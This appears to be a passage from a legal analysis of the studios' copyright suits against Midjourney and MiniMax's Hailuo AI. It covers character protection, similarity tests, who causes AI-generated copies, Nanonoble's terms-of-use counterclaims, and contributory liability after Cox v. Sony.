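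Nanonoble's objection about registration challenges the studios' claim of ownership. MLex's *MiniMax, Nanonoble move to dismiss studios' US copyright case* (2026) reports that Nanonoble faulted the studios for identifying no registrations that specifically cover a character. The owner of an American work must register it with the US Copyright Office before suing. But the Office registers works, including drawings of a character, and not the general idea of a character, so the studios could hardly have the registrations Nanonoble asked for. They rely instead on their registrations for the works, which Judge Blumenfeld accepted at the pleading stage.

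Midjourney's objections in the *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* are more precise, and answering them requires evidence. Midjourney contends that many of the registrations "expressly exclude materials that relate to the characters mentioned". This can happen because someone who registers a film based on earlier comics has to exclude the older material from the claim. A registration for the 2022 film *The Batman* would normally cover what the film added, and Warner Bros. Discovery would need the registrations for the comics to claim Batman himself. DC Comics is a plaintiff, so it may be able to produce them. The objection would be stronger if an older certificate were missing or belonged to a company that had not joined the suit.

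Midjourney also calls the complaint vague about chain of title, the series of transfers from a work's creator to its present owner. Tom and Jerry, for example, began at MGM, and the studios say they now belong to Turner Entertainment. *DC Comics v. Towle* helps the studios where a character has been licensed. DC and its predecessor had licensed Batman for television in 1965 and for film in 1979, and the Ninth Circuit held that DC kept its rights in the underlying character, including as it appeared in the licensed versions. But nobody in that case disputed that DC had created the Batmobile, so the court had no earlier transfers to examine. In its answer to Warner Bros. Discovery's complaint, Midjourney also pleaded lack of standing, meaning that the plaintiff is not entitled to sue. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* lists this among Midjourney's seven defences.

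Finally, Midjourney questions whether the owners of older works followed the formalities of the time. Until March 1989, published copies had to carry a copyright notice, and leaving it off could put the work in the public domain. Works published before 1964 also lost protection after 28 years unless the owner renewed the copyright. The table applies these rules to characters in the Midjourney case, using the first-appearance dates the studios give in *Disney v. Minimax*. The last column assumes the owners met every requirement.

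| Character | First appearance | Notice needed | Renewal needed | Earliest version enters the public domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superman | 1938 | Yes | Yes | 1 January 2034 |
| Batman | 1939 | Yes | Yes | 1 January 2035 |
| Wonder Woman | 1941 | Yes | Yes | 1 January 2037 |
| Spider-Man | 1962 | Yes | Yes | 1 January 2058 |
| Darth Vader | 1977 | Yes | No | 1 January 2073 |
| The Minions | 2010 | No | No | 1 January 2106 |

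A character can remain under copyright even if one work depicting it was published without a copyright notice. In 2011 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit considered posters for *The Wizard of Oz*, *Gone with the Wind* and Tom and Jerry cartoons. The posters had entered the public domain because they lacked notice. The court held that people could reproduce them, but could not use them to make new depictions of characters that the films' copyrights still covered. Midjourney therefore needs to find a defect in the works that established a character, not just in a later poster or comic. It may remove some older works from the case, but the formalities give it no argument against copyright in the Minions, Shrek or Elsa.

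### Characters that may be less distinctive

For one franchise after another, the studios claim that the characters have "expressive conceptual and physical qualities that make them distinctive and immediately recognizable". This wording closely follows the Batmobile test. It suits Batman better than the Clone Troopers, whom the studios describe almost entirely by their uniform of white armour and T-shaped visors, with coloured markings that vary by rank and unit, and with hardly any character traits. As a fallback, the studios also plead that the visual depictions are protected artwork in their own right. The trial judge in Towle's case used similar reasoning, holding in the alternative that the Batmobile was a protected sculpture.

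The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says AI could weaken a character's copyright protection. If studios or others generate enough different versions of a character, it may no longer have the consistent traits that the test requires. This risk seems small for unauthorized versions, since it would be odd if repeated infringement could destroy a copyright. It seems greater for authorized versions, so studios have reason to be careful about what they let licensees generate.

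### How similar a picture has to be

The studios also have to show that each picture copies their work. They must first prove that the tool did not produce the character independently, which is easy when a tool trained on pictures from the internet generates Shrek with his trumpet-shaped ears. They must then prove substantial similarity, meaning that the picture contains enough of the work's protected expression.

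The Ninth Circuit uses two tests for substantial similarity, and a plaintiff has to satisfy both. In the extrinsic test, the court lists the specific similarities, sets aside anything copyright doesn't protect, such as ideas and the standard features of a genre, and compares what remains. Expert witnesses can help with this. In the intrinsic test, the jury decides whether an ordinary viewer would find the two works similar in overall concept and feel.

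A Hailuo AI picture of Darth Vader, reproduced by PetaPixel, shows a figure in black armour and a cape, holding a red lightsaber in a futuristic corridor. A court would disregard the corridor, the dramatic lighting and the general idea of a villain in black, and consider the particular shape of the helmet and mask and their combination with the armour, cape and lightsaber. These features are most of what makes the figure Darth Vader, so the picture would probably pass both tests. MLex's *Disney, Universal, Warners say Chinese AI company must face US copyright claims* (2026) quotes the studios telling the judge they had included "dozens of screenshots to prove it".

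*DC Comics v. Towle* gives little guidance on how close an inexact likeness must be to infringe. Towle admitted copying the Batmobile's designs, so the Ninth Circuit did not apply the similarity test. In the *Petition for Writ Towle v DC Comics*, he complained to the Supreme Court that the judges had not analysed whether his cars copied any protected expression, and that they had gone further than other federal appeals courts in protecting characters. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. His first complaint has some force, because a court that follows the decision too casually could treat a recognizable character as proof of infringement without asking which protected features the picture contains.

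The decision is, however, very useful to the studios on indirect copying. The Batmobiles on screen did not directly copy any drawing in the comics, but Ikuta held that Towle infringed DC's rights by copying the screen versions, because they derived from DC's character. By the same reasoning, an AI company gains little by showing that its model was trained on fan art of Batman instead of film frames, because the fan artist also took the character from DC.

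Midjourney also argues that any copying was de minimis, or too trivial to count. That defense could excuse a picture with a tiny, blurred Stormtrooper in the background, but it is weak for a full-length portrait of one. Midjourney's point that only a small share of its users' pictures show the studios' characters doesn't help this defense, because a court compares each picture with the work it allegedly copies.

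### Style and actors' faces

Copyright does not protect a style, so an artist may use thick outlines, flat colours and round eyes without permission from whoever made them popular. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* reports Midjourney's position that its tool, like any artist, uses patterns and techniques learned from its training material. If the tool had taken only patterns and techniques from *The Simpsons*, its outputs would not infringe.

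The studios slightly blur the line between a character and the style in which it is drawn. In *Disney v. Minimax* they write that the Simpsons characters are visually distinct "due to the animation style" and claim a distinctive animation style for *Teen Titans Go!*. Style can help viewers recognize Bart Simpson, but Disney cannot own it separately from Bart. In practice, style is sometimes hard to separate from the thing drawn. In 1987 a federal court in New York found that a poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* infringed Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover of the view west from Manhattan. The poster's artist had borrowed Steinberg's style but also copied details of particular buildings.

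The Decoder reports that Warner Bros. Discovery compares Midjourney's pictures with stills of Christian Bale as Batman in *The Dark Knight*. The studio can claim the costume and the character, but not Bale's face. California and many other states give people a right of publicity, which lets them object to commercial uses of their likeness. This right can conflict with the copyright in a character. Two actors from the sitcom *Cheers* sued over robots in airport bars that resembled them, and in 1997 the Ninth Circuit let their claim continue even though the bars' operator had a licence for the characters.

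Jenner & Block (2015), the firm that now represents the studios, quoted an earlier ruling that James Bond's qualities "remain constant despite the change in actors". Warner Bros. Discovery could therefore sue over a picture of Batman with a stranger's face. It could not claim copyright in the character over a picture of Christian Bale, who has played Batman, in a plain suit, though copying a particular film frame could still infringe the film's copyright.

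### A masked vigilante

A user who asks for "a masked vigilante on a rooftop at night" might get a man in a dark mask and cape above a city. Warner Bros. Discovery doesn't own that figure. Zorro had a mask, a cape and a secret identity 20 years before Batman. If the tool adds pointed ears, a yellow utility belt and a bat emblem on the chest, the man is Batman, and the studio's case is strong even though the user never named him. The wording of the prompt may still help decide who is responsible for the picture.

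Two old cases about Superman suggest where the line falls between copying a character and using a general idea. In 1940 a federal appeals court in New York held that a hero called Wonder Man infringed, although his costume was red and Superman's was blue. Like Superman, Wonder Man hid his strength under ordinary clothes, stopped bullets and leapt over buildings. The court added that nobody could own the general idea of a benevolent strongman. In 1983 the same court rejected a claim over *The Greatest American Hero*, a television series about a clumsy teacher who could barely control his flying suit. A single AI-generated picture contains much less story than a comic or a series, so the comparison will depend mostly on the costume.

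### Mickey Mouse and Puss in Boots

*Steamboat Willie*, the 1928 cartoon that made Mickey Mouse famous, entered the US public domain on 1 January 2024. Anyone may now copy its black-and-white mouse and put him in new stories. Disney still has copyright in later versions, but only in what they added. Under the rule applied in *DC Comics v. Towle*, the maker of a new version owns only original contributions that are "more than trivial", and these do not extend the protection of the older material. A slightly rounder face probably would not qualify, but the sorcerer's robe and starred hat that Mickey wears in *Fantasia* (1940) probably do, and would stay protected until the end of 2035.

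A user who types "Mickey Mouse" into an AI tool does not specify which year's version of the character they want. The model may have learned from every version, and its picture may mix features in the public domain with features still under copyright. A court would have to examine the picture feature by feature.

The broad protection the studios want now may eventually leave them with less protection for later versions of their characters. The more a character is defined by lasting traits rather than appearance, the less a redesign adds, and the more enters the public domain when the first version's copyright expires. In *DC Comics v. Towle*, Ikuta questioned whether a new version of a character could ever contain separately protected elements, but left the question open.

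Trademark law gives Mickey some protection for as long as Disney keeps using the mark. A trademark stops others from misleading customers about who made or approved a product, but it gives no general right to prevent copying. In 2003 the Supreme Court warned against using trademark law to revive an expired copyright. The studios accuse MiniMax of falsely implying that they endorse Hailuo AI, but they bring only copyright claims.

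The studios' letter to MiniMax names Puss in Boots but not Mickey. Charles Perrault published the best-known version of the tale in 1697, so DreamWorks owns neither the name nor the idea of a cat in boots. It can claim the combination the studios describe: a small orange tabby with a rapier, an enormous feather in his hat and large green eyes. DreamWorks would have no claim if Hailuo AI drew a grey cat in boots from the fairy tale.

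### Homer Simpson in oils

If a user asks for Homer Simpson as a seventeenth-century oil painting, the result might look nothing like the programme's animation. The change of style would do little to avoid infringement, though, if the painting kept his two strands of hair, his bulging eyes and his doughnut. The copyright owner has the exclusive right to adapt a work, and under *DC Comics v. Towle* a character can remain protected even if its appearance changes. In an earlier case discussed in *Towle*, about a car called Eleanor in the two versions of *Gone in 60 Seconds*, the Ninth Circuit gave no weight to the car being a yellow Mustang in one film and a silver Shelby in the other. Whether the painting would be excused as parody or fan art is a separate question of fair use.

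If the prompt names Homer but the tool produces an ordinary bald man in a white shirt eating a doughnut, Disney has no good claim to the picture. A request for a picture of the user's own family "in the style of *The Simpsons*" should also be safe if the tool borrows only the drawing style, but not if it gives the user's mother Marge's tall blue hair.

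## Who makes the picture, the user or the company

One Midjourney subscriber typed the word "yoda", got a picture of Yoda and posted it on Reddit. The subscriber asked for that copy, and Midjourney's software produced it. US courts choose between the two by asking whose conduct caused the copying, a requirement they call volitional conduct. A company whose conduct did not cause a copy is not a direct infringer, even if its machines produced it.

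Whether the user or the company makes the picture affects what the studios must prove. Whoever copies a protected picture is liable for direct infringement, even if they didn't know it was protected or intend to infringe. If the user did the copying, the studios can still sue the company for secondary infringement, but they have to prove more, such as what the company intended or could have prevented.

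The studios therefore plead secondary infringement only as a fallback, in case subscribers are found to be the "volitional actors". In the *Joint Rule 26(f) Report*, Disney and Universal ask whether Midjourney can "shift responsibility" to its subscribers, which treats volition as a defense. Midjourney asks whether the studios can establish that it engaged in volitional conduct. Midjourney's version is closer to the law, since the Ninth Circuit requires the plaintiff to prove causation.

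### Recorders, servers and house photographs

The leading case is *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008). Cablevision, a New York cable company, planned a digital video recorder that kept recordings on its own premises instead of in the customer's home. When a customer pressed "record", a Cablevision computer stored a separate copy of the programme for that customer. Disney, Universal and Twentieth Century Fox were among the companies that sued. The federal appeals court in New York held that the customer made the copies, and it compared Cablevision to a shop that lets people use its photocopier. The shop does the copying if an employee makes copies on request, but not if the customer operates a machine that obeys automatically.

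Cablevision chose which channels its customers could record. The court thought this too remote from the copying to matter, because Cablevision did not control what the channels broadcast. The court contrasted the recorder with video on demand, where the company picks the individual programmes in advance.

The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the judges in Los Angeles, applied the requirement in *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017). Giganews ran servers for Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. Users posted photographs belonging to Perfect 10, a publisher of nude pictures, and the servers automatically stored the photographs and sent them to anyone who requested them. The court held that Giganews had not directly infringed. It explained that the word "volition" is misleading because the requirement concerns cause, not choice. The defendant must be the proximate cause of the copying, meaning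 a cause close enough to the result for the law to assign responsibility.

In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held the property website Zillow liable for some of the photographs it displayed but not for others. The court considered whether Zillow had exercised control beyond the general running of a website, selected the material, or instigated the copying. VHT photographed houses for estate agents, who sent the pictures to Zillow. Zillow's software posted them automatically, and the court held that Zillow did not directly infringe by showing them on its listing pages. Zillow also had a home-design section, where its staff had selected 3,921 of VHT's photographs and tagged them so that visitors could search for them. Zillow was liable for those. It was not liable for about 2,000 others in the same section that visitors could see but staff had not tagged.

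In each of these cases, a broadcaster, a Usenet user or an estate agent supplied the work, and the system only stored it and passed it on. A Midjourney user who types "yoda" supplies only a name, and the model generates the ears, the robe and the green skin. The precedents therefore fit AI generators badly, and each side has to stretch them.

### The virtual vending machine

Disney and Universal call Midjourney a "virtual vending machine", and all three studios use the phrase against MiniMax. A vending machine's operator decides what to stock, even though the customer presses the button. In their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement*, Disney and Universal argue that Midjourney likewise chose which works to train on, and so which characters subscribers could get.

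They also point to content in the pictures that users didn't request. When Gary Marcus and Reid Southen asked for a "protocol droid from classic sci-fi movie", Midjourney returned C-3PO, the protocol droid from *Star Wars*, but also R2-D2, a different kind of droid. The studios' own one-word prompt "Pixar" produced Sulley, the furry blue monster from *Monsters, Inc.*, and it is hard to argue that the person who typed it caused Sulley in particular to appear.

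According to *Disney v. Minimax*, Hailuo AI has a feature called Prompt Optimizer that by default rewrites each subscriber's prompt before the model receives it. The studios mention this mainly to show that MiniMax could filter prompts, but it may help them more on causation. If MiniMax's records show that the optimizer turned a vague request into a detailed description of Batman, then MiniMax's software, rather than the subscriber, wrote the description that produced the image.

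The best judicial support for the vending-machine argument comes from Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent in a 2014 Supreme Court case. The majority ruled against Aereo, a company that let subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet through tiny rented antennas, because it resembled cable television. Scalia would have held that Aereo was not directly liable. He contrasted it with video-on-demand services, which he considered directly liable because, although they respond automatically to their users as photocopiers do, "they choose the content". The Ninth Circuit later held in *Giganews* that the Aereo decision had left the volitional-conduct requirement in place.

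The argument is weakest in its claim that Midjourney chose the studios' works. Someone who stocks a vending machine picks each product, but Midjourney's founder has said that the company gathered everything it could, which is arguably not choosing. Cablevision did choose its channels, and that did not make it the copier. The studios can reply that Midjourney filtered its collection before training, and that it has trained new models from scratch several times and could have left their works out each time. A court would still have to decide whether keeping pictures of Yoda in a collection of billions is more like choosing a channel or choosing a programme.

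### Midjourney's defence that it supplies a tool

Midjourney states its position in the *Joint Rule 26(f) Report*: "Midjourney users—not Midjourney—prompt the tool to create or animate images." The software handles a request for Yoda exactly as it handles a request for a dog in a hat. According to Bloomberg Government, Midjourney also said in its answer to the first suit that the tool creates each work from scratch and that the company cannot actively police tens of millions of users.

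This defence has a good policy reason behind it. Direct infringement requires no knowledge, so a company that counts as the maker of every picture is liable for every infringing one, even if it resembles an obscure illustrator's character that nobody at the company has heard of. Filters can block Darth Vader, but no filter recognizes every protected drawing. Courts developed the volitional-conduct requirement to spare internet companies this liability without knowledge when copying is automatic.

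The defence is hard to reconcile with another of Midjourney's arguments, that its models learn patterns and techniques from their training material as any artist does. An artist who paints Darth Vader for a paying customer makes an infringing copy, even though the customer chose the subject, and so does a copy shop whose employee operates the machine. If Midjourney compares its models to artists to defend training, the studios can apply the same comparison to the pictures it produces. Midjourney's best response is that the software is not its employee, and *Cartoon Network* does treat an automatic system differently from a person. But the system in that case only recorded what the customer had chosen and did not have to determine what anything should look like.

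Two decisions from outside this litigation support the view that the company makes the picture. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over an AI-generated picture to be its authors. Authorship is a separate issue from infringement, since a person who records a film on a DVR makes a copy without being an author. Still, it would be odd to hold users solely responsible for a picture they control too little to own. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI, rather than its users, was responsible when ChatGPT reproduced German song lyrics in response to simple prompts, partly because OpenAI had chosen the training material and was responsible for the model. German law has no direct equivalent of volitional conduct, so a Californian judge might find the reasoning useful but could not simply adopt it.

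American lawyers disagree. Robert Rosenberg of Moses & Singer told Bloomberg Government, "YouTube didn't create the work. Midjourney created the work." Randall McCarthy of Hall Estill said that users may alter what the tool gives them, and that nobody infringes before finishing a painting. His second point seems doubtful as a general rule, because the Ninth Circuit held in 1992 that copying at an intermediate stage can infringe whatever the finished product looks like, although it excused the copying in that case as fair use.

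Judge Blumenfeld did not have to choose between the two accounts, since, as Bloomberg Law reports, he found both kinds of infringement plausible.

### Pictures on the company's own pages

Midjourney's defense is weaker for the pictures it shows on its own website. The right to display a work publicly is separate from the right to copy it, so a court could hold that a subscriber made a picture and that Midjourney displayed it. In the *Joint Rule 26(f) Report*, Midjourney describes the studios' direct infringement claim about outputs as a claim about displaying them on its site, and leaves out their claim that it also makes them.

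Disney and Universal searched Midjourney's Explore page for 32 characters and titles, from Iron Man to *Kung Fu Panda*, and printed the results. The page is open to non-subscribers. Subscribers' pictures are public by default, and only the more expensive plans let them keep their work private. The estate agents in the Zillow case sent in photographs because they wanted buyers to see them, but a Midjourney subscriber may only have wanted a picture. In that case, Midjourney's default settings did more than the subscriber to make the picture public.

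Much depends on whether employees or software select the pictures on the page. The studios allege, on information and belief, that Midjourney curates the search results. If employees choose or rank them, the results resemble the photographs that Zillow's staff tagged. If software just returns every picture whose prompt contains the word "Shrek", Midjourney can compare the page to Zillow's ordinary listings. The same question applies to Midjourney TV, the continuous stream of subscribers' clips, because a person or program has to decide which clip comes next.

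Automatic selection may not protect Midjourney, however. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit agreed that Google was displaying Perfect 10's photographs when it stored thumbnails on its own servers and showed them in search results, even though software had found the photographs and made the thumbnails. Google escaped liability on that claim through fair use because its search engine used the pictures to direct people to other websites, whereas Midjourney's Explore page shows people what Midjourney can do.

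In *Disney v. Minimax*, the studios make a similar claim about Hailuo AI's Explore page, which plays subscribers' videos and shows the prompts used to make them. Because these are videos, the studios also allege infringement of their public performance right.

### Five ways to get Darth Vader

Who makes the picture can depend on what the user contributes, even when the picture stays the same. Suppose a user types "Darth Vader walking around the Death Star with a red lightsaber", a prompt the studios tried on both services. The user has chosen the character, the place and the weapon, and the model has supplied the look of all three. Midjourney's defence is strongest here, because the user knows what the picture will show and asks for it. But a court could find that the user and the company both caused the copy. In *Cartoon Network* the judges left open whether a company could contribute so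 much to a copy that it should be directly liable even though someone else made it. A generator that draws the whole picture is a good candidate for that kind of liability.

A user can also get Vader without naming him. Marcus and Southen typed "black armor with light sword, movie screencap" and got Vader, along with the Mandalorian. They were looking for this result, and "light sword" is a strong hint. A user who writes such a prompt to get round a filter has chosen Vader as surely as one who names him, but a child who likes knights and glowing swords could write it without having him in mind. If users alone make the pictures, that child directly infringes the copyright in a film they may never have seen, because innocence is no defence. "Superhero fight scene", which produced Spider-Man, is a clearer example of a prompt that doesn't specify a character, and the studios' case for direct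 liability is strongest on prompts like that.

The company's position is stronger if the user uploads a still of Vader from *Star Wars* and asks the service to animate it. The user has already made one copy by uploading the protected picture, and the material came from outside the company, as with Usenet or Zillow. That comparison holds for the first frame but gets weaker with every frame after it. If Vader turns round, the model has to generate the back of his helmet, which it can do accurately only because it was trained on other pictures of him. Disney could argue that the user copied the still and the company made the rest of the clip. A user who animates a picture that Midjourney generated earlier has not supplied the protected picture, so that situation is closer to the first case.

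A company can't rely on the volition argument if its own staff type the prompt for an advert, because they are the users and the company is liable for what they do at work. So it matters who made the clips in MiniMax's promotional posts. If an independent video maker made a clip, MiniMax could still argue that it did not make the copy, but it would have trouble denying that it displayed the clip on its own account.

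In the last case, a lawyer for Disney types the Darth Vader prompt. The prompt and the picture are the same as in the first case, but the user works for the copyright owner.

### The 52 Hailuo videos

In its motion to dismiss, Nanonoble argued that the 52 videos the studios' lawyers made with Hailuo AI could not infringe because an owner cannot infringe its own copyright. This argument assumes that the user, rather than the company, makes the videos.

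If MiniMax makes the picture, the lawyer only ordered it, and an investigator's order does not usually excuse the person who fills it. In 1994 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit rejected a photo shop's argument that it had permission to copy portraits by the company Olan Mills because the company's own investigator had requested the copies. The court reasoned that Olan Mills had sent the investigator to help stop the copying, not to authorize it. However, an employee made those copies, while Hailuo AI is automatic. A court that followed *Cartoon Network* instead would treat the lawyer as the copier and might well accept Nanonoble's objection.

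The studios may have another way around this problem. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Disney seeks to invalidate Hailuo AI's Terms of Use* reads part of their later response to Nanonoble as suggesting that the infringement happens before the investigator generates anything. In that case it wouldn't matter who typed the prompt, but the claim would rest more on training, or on the contested theory that the finished model contains copies of the studios' works. The studios have much less evidence about either.

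The videos can still help show what Hailuo AI gives its customers. Chat GPT Is Eating the World suggests that their value as evidence probably depends on whether the investigators used adversarial prompts, which are designed to force an unusual result. The prompts in the complaint are not adversarial. They include "Minions", "Kung Fu Panda" and "The Boss Baby", which ordinary subscribers might well type.

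To prove that subscribers did so, the studios cite eight posts by people they identify as Hailuo AI subscribers. Six have come up already, including the Spider-Man and Simpsons posts from accounts that had also made joint posts with Hailuo AI. The other two are a TikTok video of the Joker with more than 1,000 likes and an Instagram video of Elsa. The Elsa video is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from the same account as the Simpsons post. The posts also don't show where the subscribers were when they made the clips, which could matter if MiniMax argues that some copies were made for people abroad. MiniMax's logs of prompts and outputs would be far better evidence.

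Disney and Universal have more of this material against Midjourney. Besides the 31 comparisons they printed from their own prompts, they have Marcus and Southen's results, the Explore page, and nine Reddit posts with titles such as "The Life of Shrek Beyond the Swamp". Some of the posts include the prompt. When someone asked to see an example under a set of *Frozen* pictures, the person who had made them supplied one.

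Midjourney says in the *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* that the studios' employees and partners, including visual-effects companies, have used its service professionally and may have made some of the pictures of the studios' characters. A picture of Buzz Lightyear that a Disney employee made for Disney, with authority to do so, would not infringe Disney's copyright. So the studios cannot assume that every Buzz Lightyear on the Explore page is unauthorized, though authorized work probably doesn't account for most of them.

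### Nanonoble's counterclaims

After Judge Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the case, Nanonoble used the lawyers' videos in a different argument against the studios. According to MLex's *Nanonoble says it's shielded from movie studios' US copyright claims* (2026), published on 5 June, the company argues that the studios' attorneys, investigators and other agents were acting on the studios' behalf when they signed in to Hailuo AI, accepted its terms of use and typed the prompts, so the terms bind the studios.

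Under the terms, as Nanonoble quotes them, a user's prompts and outputs must not infringe anyone's intellectual property, and users must not do anything that may expose the company to liability. They must also "defend, indemnify, and hold harmless" Nanonoble against claims related to their use of the tool. Nanonoble brings one counterclaim for breach of the terms and another for indemnity, which Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Is turnabout fair play* describes as a demand that the studios cover Nanonoble's liability if the studios win. If a jury awarded the studios $10 million and the indemnity covered all of it, they would owe the $10 million back, and owing Nanonoble's legal fees as well could leave them with a net loss. The blogger knew of no earlier counterclaim like it in the copyright suits against AI companies.

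Nanonoble's arguments are hard to reconcile. It argued in its motion that the studios could not infringe their own copyrights by making the videos. If so, the videos did not infringe, and the lawyers kept their promise not to generate infringing outputs. A defendant may plead inconsistent positions, and Nanonoble can fall back on the broader term about exposing the company to liability. But it cannot win both the argument that the videos did not infringe and the argument that the lawyers broke their promise by generating infringing ones.

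The studios have a similar difficulty, because they want to use the videos as evidence that Hailuo AI infringes while denying that their own lawyers did anything wrong in making them. They could argue that the lawyers' copying was fair use. In *Jartech v. Clancy* (1982), the Ninth Circuit excused city officials who had copied parts of adult films as evidence for a legal proceeding. Chat GPT Is Eating the World points out that it would be awkward to call the videos fair use, or to insist on the studios' right to copy their own characters, while presenting the same videos as examples of infringement. The studios can probably manage this tension, because a lawyer's reason for requesting a video can be lawful even if MiniMax's reason for selling it is not.

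In their answer to the counterclaims, the studios instead challenge the terms. They repeatedly "deny that the Terms of Use are enforceable here" and list many defences. Film studios rarely make this argument, since their own streaming services depend on terms of use.

They have some good arguments. California courts generally read an indemnity clause as covering only claims by outsiders, unless it plainly covers claims between the parties to the contract too. If California law governs Hailuo AI's terms, Nanonoble will need clearer words than "any claim". A California statute also bars contracts that excuse people in advance from responsibility for their own wilful wrongs or violations of law, and the studios accuse MiniMax of infringing wilfully.

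The scope of the indemnity is also a problem for Nanonoble. The studios' claim about training concerns copying done before their lawyers opened an account, so it hardly arises out of the lawyers' use of the tool. The same is true of the claims about other subscribers' clips and MiniMax's advertising. Nanonoble's best argument rests on the looser phrase "relating to", but even read generously, that phrase might cover little beyond the 52 videos. If those videos do not infringe, the studios will recover no damages for them, and there will be little for the indemnity to repay.

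When the studios filed their answer, Judge Blumenfeld had not yet ruled on whether the terms bind them. He has a practical reason to be cautious about enforcing the indemnity. A copyright owner usually has to open an account, and accept the terms, to find out what an AI generator produces. If those terms made the owner pay for any lawsuit that followed, the owner would lose the benefit of suing by testing the service.

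## Responsibility for what users generate

If a court decides that the subscriber who types "yoda" makes the picture, the studios can hold Midjourney liable for that copy only by showing that it is responsible for the subscriber's infringement. US law has two theories for this, which the Supreme Court described in a 2005 opinion reprinted in Open Casebook's *Secondary Liability and TPMs*. A defendant infringes contributorily by "intentionally inducing or encouraging direct infringement", and vicariously by profiting from direct infringement while declining to stop or limit it.

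Under both theories, the studios must show that a user actually infringed. Midjourney disputes user infringement in the *Joint Rule 26(f) Report*, describing many of its users' pictures of popular characters as commentary or non-commercial fan art. Nanonoble is less able to dispute it, because AI Law Wiki's *Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the studios' examples of clips that other people had posted.

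Contributory infringement also depends on what the company knew and intended. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *17.21 Secondary Liability—Contributory Infringement—Elements and Burden of Proof*, requires that the defendant knew, or had reason to know, of the infringement and intentionally induced it or materially contributed to it.

To be liable for vicarious infringement, a company must have both the legal right and the practical ability to stop or limit the infringement, and it must profit directly from it. It can be liable even if it does not know about the infringement. CALI's *Indirect Infringement* gives the example of a department store owner who was liable for counterfeit goods that an independent seller sold on the premises without the owner's knowledge.

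| What the studios must prove | Contributory infringement | Vicarious infringement |
|---|---|---|
| A user infringed | Yes | Yes |
| The company knew about infringement | Yes | No |
| The company intended infringement | Yes | No |
| The company could have stopped or limited it | No | Yes |
| The company profited directly from it | No | Yes |

### From the Betamax to file sharing

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) now governs contributory infringement. It builds on two earlier decisions, the older of which Universal and Disney lost.

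The studios had sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder that went on sale in 1975. They argued that Sony was responsible for the copies viewers made of films shown on television. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for Sony because viewers could also record a programme to watch later, which the Court considered lawful. Since the machine was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", selling it to the public did not make Sony a contributory infringer, even if Sony could expect some buyers to break the law.

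Midjourney uses almost the same phrase in the *Joint Rule 26(f) Report*, and its service easily meets the description. Midjourney cites magazine covers, national advertisements and the set designs for an Oscar-winning film. The comparison with Sony is less apt in another respect, because Midjourney's computers handle every request, while Sony had no further part in what buyers did with the recorder at home.

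*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) limited the protection that Sony had won. Grokster and another company gave away file-sharing software that had lawful uses but was used mostly to share music and films illegally. The Supreme Court held that a jury could find the companies liable because they had set out to attract infringers. They had advertised to users of earlier infringing services, made no attempt to filter files, and earned more as people used the software more. The Court added that a failure to prevent infringement can support other evidence of intent, but is not enough by itself if the product has substantial lawful uses.

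In *Columbia Pictures Industries v. Fung* (2013), the Ninth Circuit applied this rule to Fung, who ran websites for finding files on the BitTorrent file-sharing system. The court held that liability requires the distribution of a device or product, acts of infringement, the aim of promoting infringing use, and causation. It also held that the rule covers online services. The most important evidence of intent was that Fung had encouraged users to upload files for copyrighted material.

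### What *Cox* requires

Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony Music and other record companies hired a firm to trace illegal file sharing, and over about two years the firm sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying the connections involved. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts. By Sony's count, it permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period but cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

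On 25 March 2026 all nine justices agreed that Cox was not contributorily liable. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent in only two ways. It can show inducement, meaning that the provider "actively encourages infringement through specific acts", or it can show that the provider tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. A provider is not liable merely for knowing that customers will infringe and doing too little about it.

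The studios have little hope of proving that Midjourney or Hailuo AI is tailored to infringement, because each can draw many things that nobody owns. They would therefore need to prove inducement. Disney's and Universal's letters prove that Midjourney knew about the alleged infringement, but under *Cox* a company can know exactly what its customers are doing and still lack the necessary intent. The studios could reply that Cox only carried data, while an AI model supplies a character's details, such as the robe and green skin. That is a good point, but it supports a claim of direct infringement, since it means the company itself makes the picture.

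The letters would have been more useful under the Ninth Circuit's older test, which could make an online service liable if it knew that specific infringing material was available on its system and failed to take "simple measures" to prevent more. The law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, wrote that the majority in *Cox* "seemingly rejected" liability based on knowledge plus material contribution. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction, revised in June 2026, quotes *Cox* in its commentary but still lets judges use the words "materially contributed to". That wording might confuse a jury, but a trial judge has to follow the Supreme Court where the instruction conflicts with *Cox*.

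Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined only by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting intent to two kinds of proof. She would have left open liability for aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from near-certain knowledge. Her example was someone who hands over a gun knowing that the other person will shoot somebody with it. The studios would have a better case under her approach, because Midjourney can hardly doubt that a subscriber who types "Darth Vader" will get an image of him.

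The Supreme Court declined to review the vicarious infringement claim against Cox, which the appeals court had rejected because Cox did not profit directly from its subscribers' infringement.

### NVIDIA, Meta and OpenAI

Since March, judges have let contributory infringement claims proceed where the plaintiff could identify something the company built or did specifically to help or encourage people to infringe. One is the claim against MiniMax over what users prompt Hailuo AI to make. Two others involve AI companies but don't concern users' prompts.

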